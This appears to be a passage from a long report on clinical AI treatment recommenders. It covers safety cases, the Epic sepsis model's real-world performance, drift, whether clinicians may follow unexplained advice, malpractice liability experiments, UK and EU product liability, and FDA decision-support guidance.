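Nobody appears to have published a complete safety case for a large language model that recommends treatment. The closest examples are for simpler programs that talk to patients. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) presents two safety cases, one for an agent that tells patients with gestational diabetes how much insulin to take and another for an agent already used in NHS hospitals. The main hazards for the insulin agent are giving a wrong dose and giving no dose. The hospital agent sorts what a patient says into fixed categories, so an engineer can list the ways the sorting might fail.

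A team can check all 25 of the AI Clinician's actions against a list of hazards, but it can't check every care plan a language model might write, because the number of possible plans is unlimited. It would still be worth asking what a plan might leave out, since most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions.

A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out that existing safety methods suit software that always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 50 answers to a question. Asking once will miss the problem 98% of the time, and a team would have to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. The paper proposes adding evidence from explanations to the NHS's safety documents. Explanations might help engineers find faults,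 but they have done little to help clinicians reject bad advice.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) offers a general pattern for safety cases, for both narrow and general-purpose systems. It places the new hazards of advanced models within a wider case that also covers social and ethical questions. The pattern only organises the argument, so each hospital or developer would still have to supply the evidence.

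### New hazards in an approved system

Even after a regulator approves a recommender, its safety still has to be shown where it is used, because hospitals connect the same product to different equipment. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines software made by Paige that marks suspected cancer on images of biopsy slides and grades it. Two of the paper's authors work for Paige. The cancer detector was already approved in the US and the UK when three NHS trusts began using the software in a study.

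Pathologists at the three trusts used the software in the same way, but each trust had a different technical set-up. One did not want Paige's system to have access to patients' identities, so its own software removed them from the slides before sending them and reattached the results afterwards. This protected privacy but created a new risk that a patient would get someone else's result. To control this risk, the trust added a unique link that opens only the results for the patient whose record the pathologist is viewing.

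The analysis lists eight hazards, including a missed cancer, a false alarm and a late result. Local practice affects how serious they are. This hospital cuts several sections from each biopsy and spreads them over two slides, so a cancer that the software misses on one slide may still show up on the other. A hospital that prepared its slides differently would have to assess the risk again.

### The Epic sepsis model

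The best-known example of the risk of skipping local checks is a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company. The model alerts staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, but it does not recommend treatment. More than half of American hospitals used it, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the tool scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The score was lower partly because the researchers ignored alerts that came after a clinician had started to act, since those gave staff no new information. The tool raised an alert for nearly one in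 five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

Results elsewhere varied so widely that a hospital could not have predicted its own from a single published figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 from a review by Northwell Health researchers, who searched for studies of Epic's tools published up to August 2025.

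Epic released a second version in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, which was a clear improvement, but results still differed a lot between institutions and most alerts were false. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that its accuracy and how early it warned depended heavily on how they defined sepsis.

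A sepsis model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms, because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model flags 80% of those 50 and 15% of the others. It will flag 40 patients with sepsis and about 143 without, so only 22% of its alerts will be right.

A model can work well without being trained locally. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model that Duke University's health system had built for itself. It scored above 0.90 at all four emergency departments of a different health system, though that health system still had to test the model to find this out.

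A recommender is harder to validate locally than an alert, because no later test shows whether a dose was right. A hospital can still check that the system receives the correct measurements, count how often it breaks safety rules like the four above, and ask its specialists to review the cases where the system's doses differ most from their own.

Averages for a whole hospital can also hide poor advice for some groups. University of Michigan IHPI reports that the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Checking the advice for smaller groups takes many patients from each group. If a hospital reviewed the advice for 30 patients who resembled the man with pneumonia and found nothing unsafe, the true rate of unsafe advice for such patients could still be as high as about 10%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

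### Drift, updates and incident reports

A recommender can get worse without anyone altering it, because the patients change or staff treat them differently. Engineers call this drift. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19. These models are very sensitive to admission criteria, which vary with how full the unit is. Sepsis recommenders could drift too. If doctors began to start vasopressors earlier, patients on 0.2 micrograms would on average be less ill than those on that dose in the training data.

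When a hospital uses a language model over the internet, the supplier may change the version without the hospital noticing. Changes to the surrounding software can matter even more. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested models on 200 radiology questions while varying the evidence they saw, how they looked it up and how much computing time they had. These conditions affected every measure of safety more than the choice of model family did, and higher accuracy did not reliably bring greater safety. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ for care plans, but the results are still a good reason to repeat safety tests after a change to the search tool or the prompt, as well as after a change of model.

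Some faults will appear only once a recommender is in use. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives hospitals a standard form for incidents and near misses, a log for prompts and model versions, and a plan for an oversight committee. A report that a model recommended the wrong antibiotic is much more useful if someone can use the log to find out which version produced the advice and whether other patients got the same answer.

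Clinicians can do part of this work. The man's doctor can notice that the screen shows the wrong norepinephrine dose, reject the advice and report it, but she cannot detect a gradual decline. Suppose she sees 20 recommendations a month and the share that are unsafe doubles from 1% to 2%. She would go from seeing an unsafe one every five months to one every two or three, which could easily be chance. A hospital that logged 2,000 recommendations a month would see unsafe ones rise from about 20 to about 40, provided someone reviewed them. The hospital therefore has to validate the system locally, check how it performs in subgroups, monitor it for drift and test it after updates. It also has to collect and compare the incident reports.

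NHS organisations in England have a statutory duty to assess the clinical risks of their digital systems, but many are not doing so. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes a survey that found 14,848 digital health technologies in use, most of them presumably not AI. About 70% had no documented safety assurance, and only 17% were fully assured. On average, each organisation that replied had about 70 technologies and the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer to oversee them. Clinicians or senior managers often did this work alongside another job.

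## Can a clinician be justified in following advice nobody can explain?

Even a hospital that carefully validates and monitors a recommender may be unable to say why it gave particular advice. Suppose the man with pneumonia gets another 500 ml of fluid because the system recommended it, and his daughter asks the doctor why. "The computer advised it" sounds like a poor answer, and ethicists disagree about whether it could ever be a good one.

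### The argument from justification

The case against following such advice runs as follows:

1. A clinician may give a treatment only if she can justify it.
2. She can justify it only if she has access to the reasons for it.
3. An opaque system does not give her those reasons.
4. So she may not give a treatment because an opaque system recommended it.

Few people would reject the first premise. The dispute is mostly about the second, because "reasons" is ambiguous. It could mean how the treatment works in the body, how the system reached its recommendation, or the evidence that patients do better when doctors follow the system. The argument succeeds only if a doctor needs to know how the system reached its recommendation.

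The conclusion is also limited, because the system's opacity matters much less when the doctor has her own grounds for giving the man extra fluid. She has such grounds if an ultrasound shows that the fluid would make his heart pump more, and if his lungs can tolerate it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Two authors came up repeatedly in those papers. Floridi wants explicability added to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly), while the ethicist Alex London puts accuracy first.

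### The reply from reliability

London and those who agree point out that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood. These prescriptions are justified because there is evidence that the drugs help.

A good explanation can also support a bad treatment. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Until then, a surgeon could give a patient clear reasons for an operation more drastic than she needed.

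Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this reply into a theory they call computational reliabilism. On their view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust its dose without following the calculation, provided there is good evidence that the program is reliable. They list four kinds of evidence:

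- developers have checked its results against known answers and real data
- the results do not depend on arbitrary choices in building the model
- it has a record of success and failure in use
- experts have examined and endorsed it.

Durán and Jongsma present this as a way to trust a system without seeing inside it. But later in the same paper they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the theory is clearer without the second.

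The AI Clinician does badly on this list. The main evidence for it comes from past records, it has no published results from wards, and experts dispute its advice. The hospital insulin system described earlier does much better, because a randomised trial compared its doses with those of experienced specialists. The argument from reliability therefore supports following some opaque systems, but so far it gives a doctor little reason to follow the AI Clinician.

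Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position for different reasons. They argue that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. In experiments, explanations have seldom helped clinicians reject bad advice, which gives this concern some support. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and warn against requiring systems in clinical use to be explainable.

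### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug has the same active ingredient in every hospital, so a trial in one place is some guide to its effects in another. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argue that a machine learning model, by contrast, can do much worse even at another hospital in the same city. Their example is a system that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease. It outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand the lighting was so poor that the system could not grade many of the images.

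A recommender also gives different advice to different patients, so a trial might show that patients do better on average when doctors use it, even if its advice for some rare combination of illnesses is consistently bad. Drug trials can hide harm to a minority too, but a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led her to choose it, and she can decide against it if the trials included few people like him.

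Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with an opaque system by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. This is reasonable for age or ethnicity, if the developer publishes the figures. The comparison is harder for a man who is obese, on a ventilator and losing kidney function. His doctor would need to know how many patients had all three problems, and how good the advice was for them.

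The comparison with lithium can justify following a recommender without knowing how it works, but not without evidence that its advice helps, so it is weakest where no one has run a trial. Doctors may not know how lithium works, but trials have shown that it has an effect. With a recommender that learned from hospital records, they may know neither how it reaches its advice nor whether the advice improves survival, because confounding can make a harmful dose look helpful.

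Blackman and Veerapen also discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. Supporters of explainable AI cite this case because people could read the model and so spot the error. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. He wants hospitals to use each system only for the exact task it has been validated for.

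A trial of sending low-risk patients home would have exposed the problem only after some of them had come to harm, whereas the developers could find it by reading the model. This is a good reason for developers to inspect models before anyone uses them, but a weaker reason to put an explanation on the screen for a busy doctor, who did not build the model and may not recognise a strange pattern in it.

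Blackman and Veerapen doubt that a clinician needs an explanation. They argue that if she has other evidence about the patient, she can weigh the advice without an explanation, and if she has none, she could not assess the explanation anyway. They overlook that, even when she has other evidence, an explanation can reveal a mistaken input that she might not have discovered from the recommendation alone, as in the earlier example of the wrong norepinephrine dose.

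### When the doctor and the system disagree

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI outperforms practitioners, a practitioner will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's. That obligation holds unless something outweighs it.

A calculation shows when this is good advice. Suppose there are two options, one of them right. The doctor chooses the right one for 80% of patients and the system for 90%, and they make their mistakes independently. The table also shows what happens if the system is right only 60% of the time for a particular kind of patient.

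| Of 1,000 patients | System right 90% of the time | System right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 480 |
| Only the system right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the doctor right | 80 | 320 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Share of disagreements in which the system is right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 120 of 440 (27%) |

The doctor would do better to defer to the more accurate system, although she would then abandon the right answer in nearly a third of their disagreements. With the less accurate system, she should usually keep to her own view. The two columns can describe the same product, because a system that is right for 60% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for about 93% of the rest, has an overall accuracy of 90%.

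Whether a clinician is justified in following the advice depends on whether her patient is ordinary or unusual, and she may not know. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time for ordinary patients and 60% for unusual ones, while she is right 80% of the time for both. She should then rely on her own judgement if, before she sees the advice, there is more than a one in three chance that her patient is unusual. She can estimate that chance without knowing how the system works, but she does need results for patients like hers.

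She also needs to judge her own accuracy realistically, because patients who are difficult for the system may be difficult for her too. If she is right only half the time about the unusual patients, the system will be right in 60% of their disagreements, and she should follow its advice after all.

The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on how likely the system is to be right. Suppose the system recommends fluid, the doctor would withhold it, and the system has a 69% chance of being right. If wrongly giving fluid does three times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the expected harm is 0.31 × 3 = 0.93 for giving it and 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 for withholding it. The doctor should therefore withhold it, even though the system is probably right.

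Durán and Jongsma make the same distinction between believing a result and acting on it. They imagine a reliable program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can trust the program completely and still disagree about the treatment.

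Treatment decisions usually offer more than two options, and sometimes no option is clearly right. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, but the doctor prefers to give nothing and watch closely. She has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about bad experiences with blood thinners, which the system does not know about.

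Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule for such cases. If the doctor always deferred to the system, she would lose what she had learned from the patient, but the system would be useless if she always overruled it. Asking a second doctor takes time, and that doctor might propose a third treatment. They suggest she could instead use the disagreement as a reason to look again, and perhaps settle on a short course of the blood thinner.

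Reconsidering is sensible, but a compromise is not always safer than either original plan. A short course might expose this patient to the risk of bleeding and still fail to treat the clot. The objection to a second opinion is also weak here, since the patient is stable and the doctor planned to wait.

A system's agreement can also mislead a doctor. In the table, when the doctor and the more accurate system agree, both are wrong in about 3% of cases (20 of 740). With the less accurate system, the figure is 14% (80 of 560). The true figures may be higher, because a system trained on doctors' decisions is likely to share some of their mistakes. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that clinicians wrongly take an AI's agreement as confirmation in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

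### Whose goals the advice serves

A doctor could know that a system is reliable and still be wrong to follow it, because its advice may serve a goal that the patient does not share. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this objection to Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by survival. Some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid the side effects of more chemotherapy. Watson's ranking did not reflect that choice, and its display did not prompt the doctor to discuss it.

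The assumption that patients care most about survival is older than AI. The ASCO Post's *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* points out that cancer trials usually measure how long patients live, or how long they live without their cancer growing, and that guidelines are based on the assumption that these outcomes matter most to patients. A system trained on such trials would reflect the same assumption. The AI Clinician's builders also built it in when they rewarded the system only for patients' survival to 90 days.

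Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that this is a fault of one product, Watson, and that machine learning is well suited to including each patient's preferences. He adds that Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient decide. Durán and Jongsma likewise blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity. They propose that the system list several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each.

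McDougall wants the patient's values to determine how the computer ranks the options, and does not think it is enough to consider them after the ranking. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues suggests that the order matters. Physicians were free to ignore the system's advice, but they became much more likely to choose a treatment once the system had recommended it. A patient who knows less about medicine could be swayed at least as easily.

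Preferences can be an input, as McDougall and Di Nucci both want. In the earlier example, treatment A left 70 of 100 patients alive, 35 of them severely disabled, and treatment B left 65 alive, 13 of them severely disabled. Let death count as −100, survival without severe disability as +100 and survival with it as v, a number that the patient chooses. The average scores are:

A: (35 × 100 + 35v − 30 × 100) / 100 = 5 + 0.35v

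B: (52 × 100 + 13v − 35 × 100) / 100 = 17 + 0.13v

The scores are equal when v is about 55, so the system would recommend A to patients who gave a higher number and B to those who gave a lower one. PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool described earlier, already ranks drugs partly by what each patient wants to avoid, so this approach is practical in at least some areas of medicine.

Taking a patient's values into account is harder in intensive care. A man on a ventilator with pneumonia probably cannot say what he wants, and his family may be unable to put a number on the value of life with a severe disability. The records used to train sepsis systems also contain little information about how survivors live afterwards.

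Di Nucci himself suspects that adding the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If a system reported only that B was best, the doctor could not tell whether that came from the medical forecast or the value of v. A screen could avoid this by showing the expected deaths and disabilities first, then the ranking. The patient could then disagree with the ranking without questioning the forecast.

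### Meaningful human control with little time

Many guidelines require a human to make the final decision. Ethicists use "meaningful human control" for a stricter requirement, that people remain truly in control of important decisions and therefore morally responsible for them. As Pozzi and colleagues explain, the idea comes from debates about automated weapons. A doctor does not have this kind of control if she can press "reject" but lacks the time or information to decide whether she should.

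Omeljančiuk and colleagues set out five conditions for relying on an AI system's advice in medicine. Clinical judgement must take priority over the system's output, nobody may force clinicians to automate decisions, the output must be traceable and explainable, patients must know about the system's role, and clinicians must keep their authority, including over which tools they use. The researchers argue that a doctor has a duty to consult a tool that has proved more accurate, but no duty to defer to it.

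Their third condition is the most debatable. If it means that a doctor must be able to see how the system reached each answer, it repeats the second premise of the original argument and would exclude systems that had done well in trials. A more useful condition would be that she can find out which data the system used, which patients it has been right about and where it tends to fail.

The main practical obstacle is time. Suppose one doctor covers 12 intensive care patients, and a system gives new advice on each of them every four hours. She would get three recommendations an hour, and thinking about each for five minutes would take a quarter of her time. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a hospital may make it harder to reject advice, for example by requiring extra tests. She would then be formally allowed to overrule the system but unable to do so in practice.

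The hospital would therefore have to do most of the checking before she sees the advice. It could test the system on its own patients, flag any later patients who are unlike those in the tests, and block doses that break agreed safety rules. It could also make accepting and rejecting advice equally quick. At the bedside she would still have to check that the main measurements are right, compare the advice with a plan she has already made, and consider anything important that the record leaves out, such as the patient's wishes. This might take less than a minute if the advice matches her plan. Large differences would take longer, and the hospital would have to give her that time.

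How much a doctor should check also depends on the evidence for the system. In the insulin trial, physicians accepted nearly all of the recommended doses, so the trial is evidence that a doctor can safely approve most of that system's doses quickly for similar patients. No trial has shown the same for advice on fluid in septic shock, so the man's doctor needs her own reasons for giving the 500 ml. If she has no time to look for them, she should give the treatment she would have chosen without the system.

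## Who is answerable for harm, and what do regulators require?

A clinician who has good reasons for following an AI recommendation can still be sued if the patient is harmed. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives an invented example. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and has just recovered from diarrhoea and vomiting. Her general practitioner (GP) uses an AI system to help set the dose. It wrongly recommends an increase, and he follows it. A week later she is in hospital with a bleeding gut and needs surgery and intensive care, and she sues him.

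### When the doctor follows wrong advice

To win a negligence claim, the woman must prove that the GP owed her a duty of care, that he breached it and that the breach caused her injury. He clearly owed her a duty, so the argument will mostly be about breach. English courts use the Bolam test, under which they consider whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* applies this test to AI tools. A judge can also reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logic.

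Doctors know that a stomach upset can change how strongly warfarin acts. If the GP raised the dose without considering the patient's recent illness, the computer's recommendation would be a poor defence. But if most careful GPs would have raised the dose on the same facts, he was not negligent and her claim against him fails, even though the advice was wrong.

The family of the man with pneumonia would have a harder case. Guidelines disagree about fluid, so each side could probably find respectable experts to support it. The family would also have to show that the fluid more likely than not caused his death. Suppose 40 of 100 such patients die after the extra fluid and 35 would have died without it. If the fluid saved nobody, it caused only 5 of the 40 deaths, or one in eight, so the family would normally lose even if the doctor had been careless.

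### When the doctor rejects right advice

Now suppose the system correctly recommended a lower dose of warfarin, the GP kept the woman on the old dose, and she bled. The legal test is the same, but her lawyers can point to a warning that he ignored.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a statement on AI and liability in July 2026. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. The statement does not bind courts. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that few AI liability cases have reached court, and a search found no judgment about a clinician who followed or rejected an AI treatment recommendation.

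### Experiments with mock jurors

Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received AI advice on a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

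In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
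|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected non-standard advice, gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice, gave a non-standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' second figure as 60.07, presumably a slip for 6.07.)

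All four groups judged the doctor who rejected a recommendation for standard care most harshly. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not clearly protect the doctor. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI advice.

They also call the ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice statistically equivalent, which is too strong for the physicians' ratings. The equivalence test could rule out only differences of more than half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 points, which is about as large as the 0.72-point gap they treat as meaningful when the advice was standard. They also excluded nearly half of the American participants, mostly for unfinished surveys or failed attention checks, and all participants judged the same cancer case.

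Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants gave verdicts on radiology cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleeding and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, a third sided with the patient.

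The radiologist's workflow also affected how people judged the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI had flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

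These results give a doctor who fears a lawsuit a reason to agree with the AI. As a rough illustration, suppose 50% of jurors would find against her for following wrong advice and 75% for overriding right advice, and that both mistakes are equally likely to reach court. If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, her legal risk is 0.5p if she follows it and 0.75(1 − p) if she overrides it, so overriding is safer for her only when p is above 0.6. If she thought the advice was 55% likely to be wrong, and both mistakes would do equal harm, overriding it would be better for her patient but following it would be safer for her in court. Replacing the 75% with 53%, the figure for a radiologist who read the scan first, lowers the threshold to about 0.51 and almost removes this conflict. A doctor who records her own plan before she sees the advice may gain some legal protection, as well as a basis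 for comparing the two.

### Suing the developer or the hospital

The woman on warfarin could also sue the company that made the system. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe several obstacles to this route in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Act. Courts judge a product as it was when supplied, so later updates may not count. The producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The patient would need costly experts to find the defect in an opaque model. One wrong dose may not prove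 a defect, because a system that is right for 98 of every 100 patients still gives the other two bad advice.

The GP could ask the company to contribute to any damages he has to pay, but he would have to show that the company was liable, which raises the same problems again. The company's contract may also rule out such a claim. The Medical Protection Society has warned in Ireland that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility in their contracts (reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance*, 2026).

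Under vicarious liability, a hospital pays for the negligence of its employees, but the patient must first prove that an employee was negligent. A hospital also owes patients a duty of its own, which it might breach by installing a dosing system without training the staff, or by ignoring reports that the system gives bad advice. Lawton and colleagues consider claims for breach of this duty harder to win than claims against the doctor, because the patient needs more evidence about what caused the harm.

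The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI, including harm from updates and from learning after sale. If technical complexity makes a claim too difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, as long as this is at least probable. Suppliers cannot exclude this liability by contract. Member states must bring the directive into force by 9 December 2026, and the Medical Protection Society expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from the same day. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so patients harmed by older systems will still depend on the old rules.

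The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes similar changes for England and Wales. These include treating AI systems as products and, when the evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, letting courts presume a defect unless the producer disproves it. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The commission expects to publish its recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

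### Are clinicians liability sinks?

Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician may become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system that she did not design and cannot inspect, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Some of these researchers, including Lawton and Jia, also worked on the 2021 safety case for sepsis treatment described earlier.

In the usual design, the clinician can only accept a recommendation or replace it with her own decision. Suppose a diabetes system recommends insulin but is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The clinician may not know this, because she has not seen the training data, and the advice may lead her to doubt her own assessment. NHS England's guidance still requires a health professional to make the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

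The clinician is also the easiest person to sue. The patient can prove a case against her with ordinary medical experts, and her employer can afford to pay. Lawton and colleagues compare her with a driver whose car hands back control less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to act.

*Accidental injustice* (2024) argues that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be held solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. The Medical Protection Society likewise warns that a doctor could be "wholly liable" for following a wrong suggestion. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in shifting the cost to others.

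These warnings are partly right, but under negligence law a doctor is not liable for following a computer's mistaken advice if a responsible body of doctors would have followed it too. The experiments also suggest that jurors are fairly lenient towards doctors who follow the system's advice. When the doctor is not liable, the patient may get no compensation, because the developer is hard to sue. That may be a bigger problem than unfairness to doctors.

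There is a good case for keeping clinicians responsible for their own part in a decision. They can examine the patient, ask about a stomach upset and notice that the screen shows the wrong norepinephrine dose. If they could never be liable for accepting advice, they would have less reason to make these checks. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the existing law of contract, negligence and product liability is sufficient for English courts, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). But that law is not much help to a patient who cannot afford the experts needed to bring a claim. The taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee, which leaves fewer people to share the cost when a doctor relies on an ordinary chatbot and a patient is harmed.

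Several remedies would keep clinicians responsible for checking AI advice without making them liable for hidden defects. *Accidental injustice* proposes that clinicians and developers pool the risk, which could allow patients to be paid without a long dispute over who was at fault. The Medical Protection Society wants developers to be strictly liable for defective AI, as makers of physical products already are.

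Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the software predict outcomes rather than recommend treatments. For a patient who might need insulin, for example, it could predict blood results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the doctor and patient to decide. Doctors would find this job more familiar, but it is uncertain whether they would do it better. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw several options did no better than those who saw one recommendation, though that experiment did not test predictions of outcomes.

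Even if an employer pays the damages, the clinician is still the one found at fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in harming a patient can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They often cope by learning from the mistake, which is harder if nobody can explain why the AI system made it.

### The American exemption

American law treats some decision support as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and exempts the rest. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

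1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
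4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued this new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to regulate.

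The main change concerns software that recommends a single action. The FDA still holds that software that gives a specific treatment directive fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency does not explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

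The FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

| Exempt, or rules not enforced, if the other conditions hold | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Recommends an antidote for patients at high risk of digoxin poisoning |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Detects sepsis from the record and raises an alarm |
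| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The examples on the right often involve urgency. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people have to act quickly. The National Law Review notes that many medical settings might count as time-critical, and Covington says the FDA has not defined the term.

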